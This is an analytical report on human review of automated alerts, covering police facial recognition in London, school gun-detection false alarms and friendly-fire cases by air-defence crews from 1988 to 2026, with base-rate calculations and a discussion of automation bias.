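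Countries have not yet agreed on a dedicated international rule. At a UN conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

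The Geneva decision therefore gives an operator no new duties and sets no standard for time, workload or errors. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that existing law still requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Even a strong treaty might not restrict hurried review, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve doesn't fit that description, even if the officer approves each one in seconds. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. How such a ban would affect hurried approvals would depend on what "meaningfully" meant.

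### Whether to make review compulsory

Supporters of compulsory review can point to cases where a second judgement clearly helps. On the 100 quiet days in the running example, firing only when the operator agreed with the classifier cut the number of harmless aircraft fired on from 998 to 100. It also let through 57 more attackers, but a navy at peace might well accept that. A person can also consider things that no identification includes, such as whether an attack on a correctly identified enemy vehicle would kill too many people nearby.

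Supporters of mandatory human review also want someone to be responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that weapons that choose their own targets could erode accountability for violations of the laws of war. If an officer has to approve a strike, investigators have at least one person to question.

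Critics reply that a reviewer can make a system look safer than it is. An organisation can satisfy a review rule with a hurried operator who accepts all 1,000 alerts, including the 50 false alarms, and then tell the public that a human checked every one. The problem may get worse as classifiers improve, because people appear to make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Compulsory review also takes time, and the April 2026 doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

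The criticism about blame is harder to answer by adding reviewers. If a commander allows twenty seconds per target and an officer approves a wrong one, the officer's name will be on the record. Jovchevski and colleagues would place the fault with whoever arranged the work if the officer had no reasonable chance to check. A rule that requires a signature but not enough time to check the target makes it easier to blame the wrong person.

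These objections apply more to compulsory review without conditions than to review itself. A regulator could require organisations to plant wrong labels while reviewers work at their normal pace, and to report how many the reviewers caught. If reviewers catch about half, roughly 100 planted errors would measure the rate to within 10 percentage points. A face-matching unit could plant two a week for a year, and a ship's crew could be tested in a simulator. The organisation would also have to record how long each reviewer had and what was on the screen. Without those records, an investigator could not tell whether an officer was careless or had no chance to find the mistake.

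## Police and school alerts reviewed in daily use

In most experiments, participants must answer every few seconds and the machine is often wrong. A police officer near a facial recognition van in London may wait half an hour for an alert, and almost every alert is correct. Police records contain real base rates and workloads, and some evidence of how often officers reject a match.

### From the watchlist to the street

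Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first used it in 2016 and made it a regular tool in January 2020. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on whether the Met's policy is lawful, describes each step.

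Officers first compile a watchlist, which may include suspects, people who have missed court and offenders under court orders. In 2026 the lists have usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. The software scores how closely each passing face resembles each photograph on the list and alerts officers if a score passes the threshold, currently 0.64. It immediately deletes the facial data of anyone who does not trigger an alert and blurs their face on the screen.

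The blurring protects privacy, but it also prevents an officer watching the screen from recognising a wanted person whom the software has missed. Human review here can therefore remove false alarms but not reduce misses.

After an alert, officers compare the two pictures. College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) tells them to consider what might have misled the software, such as dim light, a head covering or a face turned towards the ground. An operator monitoring the system helps the officers in the street decide. The operator and the officers both already know that the software has found a match, as in the EU's two-person check. They also have to decide quickly, because someone walking at a normal pace covers about 80 metres in a minute.

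The Met's policy is that an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, although the Met generally expects officers to approach the person. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers should first make further enquiries, which give them an easy source of independent evidence that a ship's crew under attack often lacks.

In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking at police records on his brother and a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. Comparing faces was of limited use because the brothers looked alike, but the documents established who he was. The Met later paid Thompson a settlement and replaced the policy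 in force at the time. His challenge to the new policy failed.

### Two error rates from the same records

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment. The entries for January to August total 240 deployments, about 4.0 million faces, 2,372 alerts, 13 false alerts and about 1,230 arrests. A typical deployment lasted around five hours and produced ten alerts, or one every half hour. Alerts sometimes came much faster, as in Croydon on 16 April, when officers received 18 in under two and a half hours, about one every eight minutes.

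There are two ways to turn the 13 false alerts into an error rate:

false alerts per face = 13 / 4,000,000 = 0.0003%, or about 1 in 308,000

share of alerts that were wrong = 13 / 2,372 = 0.55%, or about 1 in 182

The first figure is roughly the risk of a false alert for a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. An officer deciding how far to believe an alert needs the second, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) publicised the first figure for the year to September 2025, a false alert rate of 0.0003% from over three million faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives 2,077 alerts for that year, 10 of them false, and 962 arrests.

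Both rates are low for the Met, but the two can differ widely. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months and received one alert, which was false. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, reports that 8 of 209 alerts were wrong in a trial in Western Australia.

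| Police force | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, January to August 2026 | 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.55% |
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Western Australia | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

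British Transport Police's railway trial had a lower error rate per face than the Met, but every alert in the trial was wrong. The Met's software correctly identified one wanted person for about every 1,700 faces, while the railway trial found none in half a million.

The official guidance, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), says that there should normally be fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 faces. A force can meet that standard even when most of its alerts are wrong. If the Met had only just met it in 2026, it would have had about 4,000 false alerts alongside its 2,359 others, and 63% of all its alerts would have been wrong.

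A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest either. About 860 of the Met's alerts in 2026, or 36%, ended in no action. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria after which officers questioned a man briefly and released him. Police said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. The software may have identified him correctly, and there may have been nothing to arrest him for. The 99.5% figure for correct identifications therefore does not measure how often a stop was worth making.

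### How often officers reject a match

The best independent evidence on officers' decisions is now old. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Met's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019, analysed 42 matches, and published their findings in July 2019.

| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match after comparing the pictures | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
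| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the system's 42 matches. They could check 22 of those, and 14 (64%) were wrong. Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because only 8 of the 42 matches had proved correct. The Met replied that its error rate was about 1 in 1,000 faces. The 81% figure is not well supported because it counts 20 unchecked matches as errors, and the Met's figure does not measure how often officers stopped the wrong person.

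If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, then officers rejected 16 of the 30 wrong matches they faced, or 53%, leaving out the four people lost in the crowd. Their review raised the share of correct matches from 21% (8 of 38) to 36% (8 of 22), but most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones. If some of the rejected matches were right, the officers did worse.

Officers seem to reject fewer wrong matches now. In the year to September 2025, they did not stop 4 of the 10 people whom the software had wrongly matched. In 2026, the Met recorded all 13 of its false alerts as "confirmed" and none as rejected from the pictures alone. If the Met follows the College of Policing's definitions, officers approached the person each time before finding out that the match was wrong.

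That may not be the officers' fault. Before anyone looked at the pictures, the odds that an alert in 2026 was correct were about 181 to 1. If briefly stopping the wrong person is as bad as letting a wanted person walk away, an officer should ignore an alert only when the evidence is at least 181 times more likely to be seen with a stranger than with the wanted person. An impression that the nose looks different is not that strong. The false alerts that remain at a high threshold are also likely to involve close lookalikes, such as Thompson and his brother.

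Officers now make the useful check in the street, where they can ask for identification. The Met reports that no false alert has led to an arrest, and that officers wrongly stopped six people in the year to September 2025, each for under five minutes. Even a short stop is an intrusion, and Thompson's experience shows that it can be frightening, but the person can prove who they are before the police take more serious action.

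### Thresholds, algorithms and demographic differences

False alerts have become much rarer. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the share of the Met's alerts that were wrong fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, though there were very few alerts in 2020. According to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, false alerts outnumbered true ones across British forces every year from 2017 to 2020, but have been the minority every year since 2022.

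A higher threshold explains only part of this. The Met kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, then raised it to 0.62 and, on 25 July 2024, to 0.64. Only 2.1% of alerts were false between January and early September 2024, and most of that period came before the increases. Better algorithms probably account for much of the earlier improvement, and better photographs or more wanted people walking past the cameras may also have contributed. After the increases, from 11 September to the end of the year, the Met recorded 453 alerts and no false ones.

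The Met's software had a much higher rate of false matches in testing than in the force's records. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested it on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, it wrongly matched about 1 face in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, because each passer-by had fewer people to resemble. At the 1-in-6,000 rate, the 4.0 million faces of 2026 would have produced about 670 false alerts instead of 13, even before allowing for the Met's longer watchlists. The Met's higher threshold must account for some of the gap. But in the first part of 2024 the Met was already recording only one false alert for every 33,435 faces, so the test may also have been harder than daily use.

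Test conditions matter even more for misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known comparisons of face recognition software, has found that leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of people in tests on police mugshots, even in databases of millions. People walking past a van do not pose for the camera as they do for a mugshot. The College of Policing treats NIST's results only as a starting point and advises forces to test their own software in realistic conditions.

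Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms' false positive rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, although some search algorithms showed no detectable difference. A Met director told the High Court that the 2023 NPL test found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports strong NPL results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia, but disproportionate differences between groups for an older Cognitec algorithm.

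The street records are harder to interpret. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that 8 of the Met's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 were of people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who passed the cameras. If everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert and a third of passers-by were Black, at least 8 of 10 false alerts would be of Black people about 0.3% of the time, rising to about 5% if half of passers-by were Black. In the 2021 census about 14% of Londoners were Black, though the share is much higher in some places where the Met uses the cameras.

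The imbalance therefore deserves more attention than the Met's answer suggests, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is worse at recognising Black faces. If the watchlist contains many Black people, a Black passer-by has more people to be mistaken for, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every ethnic group. The Met's deployment table does not give the ethnicity of passers-by or of people on the watchlist, so outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

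### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

After a gun alert, the police may arrive expecting an armed attacker, and there may be no harmless way to check first. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert was monitoring the school's cameras and flagged the empty crisp packet in his hands as a gun.

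Omnilert said that its reviewers looked at the image, thought the object in it resembled a gun and passed the alert to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal had also received the alert but did not realise that the team had cancelled it, and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

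The safety team correctly cancelled the alert before the police arrived. The cancellation did not protect the student because the alert had gone to more than one person, and not all of them stopped acting on it. More time to study the image would not have helped. The school needed a rule that nobody calls the police until the safety team has confirmed the gun, or a cancellation that the principal could not miss. Withholding the alert from everyone else would delay the response to a real attacker, so a school may prefer to send it widely. If it does, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including any officers already on their way.

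Omnilert and the district's superintendent both defended the system, saying it had worked as intended because it had sent the alert to people to check. That is true of the software and the safety team, but it poorly describes the whole response, which ended with police pointing guns at a teenager that evening. A log that recorded only the reviewers' verdict would list the case as a correctly rejected false alarm and omit the police encounter.

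In December 2025, a different failure occurred at a Florida middle school when software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and the company's human reviewers passed the alert on. The school went into lockdown and police responded. ZeroEyes argued that when reviewers are unsure, it is better to send the police than not. That approach accepts more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a gun, and it is easier to defend if the police know that the reviewers were unsure. An officer who is told only that there is a gun at the school may treat a doubtful identification as confirmed.

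Two cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, and counts like the Met's are hard to find for gun detection. But guns appear on school cameras so rarely that most alerts are probably false. Suppose a district has 1,000 cameras, each camera gives one false alert every two years, and someone brings a visible gun into view once a year. The software would then give about 500 false alerts and one real one each year. If reviewers rejected 98% of the false alerts, ten would still reach the police, along with the real one. Ten of every eleven police responses would be to something other than a gun, even though the company could accurately advertise that its reviewers stop 98% of false alarms.

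### Misses and unchecked alerts

When a wanted person walks past a camera without triggering an alert, the miss is not recorded. To measure misses, police have to put their own staff on a special watchlist, send them past the camera and count how many the software recognises. Without such a test, a force could raise its threshold until false alerts almost disappeared and not know how many wanted people it was missing.

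Tests of the software used by Essex Police, which neighbours London, show how uncertain the miss rate can be. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist in an NPL evaluation, but just over half in one by Cambridge University. The Met uses different software. If that software also recognised 89%, the Met's 2,359 correct alerts in 2026 would imply about 290 misses. If it recognised only half, there would have been about as many misses as correct alerts. The Met's false alert figures would be the same in both cases.

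Police also do not stop someone after every alert. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces and received 173 alerts, of which 143 led officers to intervene. The software's supplier announced that there were no false matches, but officers did not stop anyone after the other 30 alerts, so they could have confirmed at most 143. The NPL evaluation found a false match for about 1 face in 5,700, a rate that would produce about 62 false alerts from 353,000 faces. The force may have used a stricter threshold in the street, the evaluation may have been harder, or some of the 30 unchecked alerts may have been wrong.

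The Met's own table has similar gaps. In about 37 cases between January and August 2026, officers judged from the pictures that a match was correct but did not confirm it by speaking to the person. Six more alerts appear in the totals but not in the columns for true and false alerts. Three of the six came from one deployment at King's Cross, for which the table also lists three arrests. Even if all 43 alerts were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise only from 0.55% to 2.4%, so the gaps do not undermine the claim that the Met's alerts are usually right. They matter much more when comparing groups or years, because there are more than three times as many uncertain cases (43) as known errors (13).

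The table also has no column for how long officers looked at each pair of pictures, whether they had doubts, or how long they held a misidentified person. It would list Thompson's stop as one false alert and leave out the threat of arrest and the doubts the officers had from the start. A supervisor would need those details to tell whether officers were following the software against their own judgement.

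The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Met did not refresh officers' training in live facial recognition or officially record how many had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The government keeps no central count of arrests or convictions resulting from the technology. It plans a new law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

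A regulator could start by requiring forces to publish their miss rates. If the software recognises about 89% of people, about 150 independent passes by staff on the special watchlist would be enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The force would need to send many different people, varied in age, sex and ethnicity, and have them walk past in crowds and in bad light.

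## Air-defence crews that fired on the wrong aircraft

An air-defence crew can rarely call back a missile after firing it. Official investigators have examined mistaken firings by American crews in 1988, 2003 and 2024. The 2003 cases are the only ones in which software clearly supplied the wrong identification.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In it, Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's computers. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added their own conclusions.

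The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian airliners and military aircraft both used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American ships had received warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, new rules had stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before responding.

The Vincennes was also in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the ship was inside Iranian waters and that the admiral who approved the gunfire did not know this. One gun jammed during the airliner's flight, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off desks in the combat information center.

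The ship's radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and tracked it accurately until the missiles hit. The airliner was climbing the whole time. Its transponder sent the code 6760 in Mode III, the mode that civilian air traffic controllers use. Military aircraft can also answer in Mode III, and American crews had seen Iranian ones do so, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

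People assigned the labels. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then saw a reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor reported a possible F-14, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's IFF equipment received replies from a set distance, which did not update to follow the selected track. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the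 reply. Such a reply is equally likely whether the approaching aircraft is a fighter or an airliner, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not have changed the crew's opinion.

The main combat system, which matches each IFF reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. The table compares the system's recordings with what crew members reported during the engagement or shortly afterwards.

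| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 13,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Not measured | F-14 |

Captain Will Rogers received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, roughly 20 seconds before the order to fire. Then the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who helped keep track of nearby aircraft, began reporting a descent, though the coordinator's own console would have shown a climb. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, or called out only ranges, which listeners mistook for altitudes. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so the numbers could have sounded like a dive.

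A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Liebhaber and Feher later described Navy personnel similarly interpreting conflicting cues to fit their first assessment. Some memories of the airliner diving may also have been of its fall after it was hit. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

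The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking it. According to Crist, a quick look at the console directly in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser said there had been "no reason to doubt" the sailors. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, except that the adviser trusted colleagues rather than a machine.

Rogers was mostly watching the large screen, which could not show current altitude, and did not normally use his own console readout. By Fogarty's estimate, Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds, but the gun battle took up much of his attention. Crist put his actual decision time at less than a minute.

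At least one officer on the Vincennes, after watching the aircraft climb slowly, stood up and told the captain, Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody resolved the disagreement. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, a crew member recalled that two of the crew had identified an Iranian passenger flight and told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the captain of the Sides learned only after the shootdown that his specialists had correctly identified the civilian transponder.

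### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

MiGFlug's *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy* claims that Aegis, the Vincennes' combat system, "correctly identified" Iran Air 655 as a climbing commercial aircraft and that only the humans failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* instead reported that the crew had misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

Fogarty's evidence does not support MiGFlug's version. Aegis measured the climb and recorded the transponder code, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The crew therefore overlooked machine measurements that contradicted their own identification, rather than overriding an identification made by the machine.

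It is less clear whether correct information would have stopped the firing. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed, arguing that the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 report and that even at 13,000 feet it could have attacked within the next nine miles.

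Rogers's earlier conduct somewhat supports Crist's view. He had told his commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles, but he held fire when the aircraft reached that distance, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, and a report of a steady climb might have made him wait longer. However, he could not have waited much longer, because the aircraft would soon be too close for his missiles.

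Much of the other evidence against the aircraft did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but Fogarty thought an airline pilot busy with take-off was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The ship detected no fighter radar, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off, and none of the three American ships nearby detected the Airbus's weather radar either. The aircraft was heading towards the Vincennes, but the air route to Dubai also ran in that direction. A long list of such cues can feel convincing even when each has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

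Past experience may also have misled the crew. According to an analysis by the regional task force command, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. The challenged aircraft were nearly always military. This was a good record, but it gave crews little practice with airliners that looked suspicious.

Fogarty recommended letting the large screen show altitude and making the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. He also recommended including the transponder code in radio warnings so that pilots would know whom the ship was addressing. The Sides had included the airliner's code, 6760, in a warning in the last minute or so before the shot. The Vincennes had addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", and the airliner's pilot had no reason to answer warnings meant for an F-14.

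Warnings can also endanger aircraft. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had obeyed an American ship's instruction to turn and almost collided with another civilian aircraft. A warning that clearly identifies the aircraft is useful, but the ship's crew also needs to know where it can safely send that aircraft.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

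A British Ministry of Defence summary of the Tornado inquiry, published in 2004, explained how the first mistake happened. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base. Its IFF was not working properly, and the battery received no reply identifying it as friendly.

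The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check the track with other units. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on general threats than on recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

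The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found similar problems across the Patriot force. Mode IV, the encrypted IFF system, had performed very poorly, as in many training exercises. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the 30-day campaign involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

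There were 9 missiles and 41,000 flights, so the odds that any one object was a missile were about 1 to 4,600. For a "missile" label to be more likely right than wrong, the evidence behind it had to be more than 4,600 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. A missing IFF reply could provide only a small part of that evidence. If one friendly aircraft in ten failed to reply, a missile would be only ten times as likely to be silent.

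### Why two out of eleven is not the false positive rate

The Board counted nine engagements of missiles, and the two shootdowns bring the total to eleven, so two of eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. To calculate the classifier's false positive rate, the Board would have had to divide by the number of harmless cases instead, and nearly all of these were aircraft that no battery fired at.

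| The same two shootdowns divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| 2 million sightings of friendly aircraft (an illustrative number) | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

The third row is closest to a false positive rate, because several batteries could see the same aircraft on one flight. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings. But this calculation counts only mistakes that ended in a shootdown. If the software also mislabelled aircraft that crews decided not to engage, its false positive rate was higher, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the number of shootdowns.

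The 18% would also have changed if Iraq had fired more missiles. With 90 missile engagements and the same two mistakes, 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2%, would have hit friendly aircraft, even though the risk to each pilot would have been the same.

Two cases are too few to estimate that risk precisely. If the shootdowns are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700. Such a rare error would have been hard to detect in testing before the war. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 20,500 flights would have taken about 61,500 flights without a mistake, by the rule of three, which is more than were flown in the whole campaign.

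The Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, fixing IFF, improving the links between batteries and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would have helped most if the crews also had more information. An isolated crew with the same radar track and missing IFF reply could have waited, but would have had little basis for telling a mislabelled jet from a real missile. Waiting is also risky when real missiles are arriving. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

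### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

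The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not step in firmly enough when something was wrong.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation, in which sailors described several intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in the newer encrypted mode did not appear, and some replies did not match tracks from the radar network that ships and aircraft share. Link 16, the data link that friendly units use to exchange their positions, had also failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown.

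The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. Some sailors knew about the IFF faults, but those on watch when the ship fired did not know that IFF was not working.

Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours earlier that night. People on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets carried the tag "unknown" instead of "friendly". That belief and the tag may have reinforced each other. A working IFF system shows no friendly replies from the air when every jet has landed, but a broken one can show none while friendly jets are still flying. A crew could therefore mistake the missing replies for confirmation that all friendly aircraft had landed.

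The simplest check would have been to ask the carrier whether all its jets were back. The crew also needed to know about the IFF faults, which they could have learned about from the previous watch or a notice on the display. They could have had both pieces of information before they saw a possible missile.

Joint practice might have made these checks routine. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. The night's air-defence plan did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.

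People elsewhere in the strike group noticed the mistake but did not stop the second shot. A legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that the strike group had taken for a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches came within about a minute of each other. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew of the Gettysburg, who had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, also either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire.

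The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the accident preventable despite the pressure of combat. But in 1988 Crowe wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course, given what he believed. The Navy seems to have expected the Gettysburg's captain to do more to check his beliefs.

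### Eleven breakdowns a day

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) states that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. It attributes this figure to "one account of the report", which it does not name. The War Zone and Marine Corps Times both quote the investigation at length and describe frequent failures, but neither gives a daily count. Defense-Aerospace also mislabels the time of the shots as local when it is in Zulu (Greenwich) time. The figure may come from the investigation, but these accounts do not confirm it.

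Even if the figure is correct, it does not show how much of the day IFF was unavailable. Eleven one-minute failures would disable it for less than 1% of the day, and eleven half-hour failures for 23%. The figure is also a rate of equipment faults, not of aircraft the crew misidentified. Whether IFF was working at that moment mattered more to the crew.

A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its warships took part in the fighting, so other crews may have faced similar faults without firing on friendly jets.

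### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

On 1 March 2026, American time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the Middle East, reported that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Simkins (2026) later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three.

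It is less clear how the mistake happened. Air Data News reports that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the air to defend against drones. Analysts thought the damage could be consistent with short-range missiles fired from behind, but officials had not confirmed the weapon. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes a television interview in which Iranian pilots claimed that their own attack on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion.

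None of this shows that a classifier labelled the F-15Es as hostile. The Kuwaiti pilot may have relied on sight, radar, a controller's instructions or some combination, and each would need a different remedy.

Even less is certain about the American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM confirmed that the pilot ejected near Oman, that American forces rescued the pilot and that the cause was under investigation (statement reproduced in Newsit, *Θρίλερ στα Στενά του Ορμούζ*, 2026).

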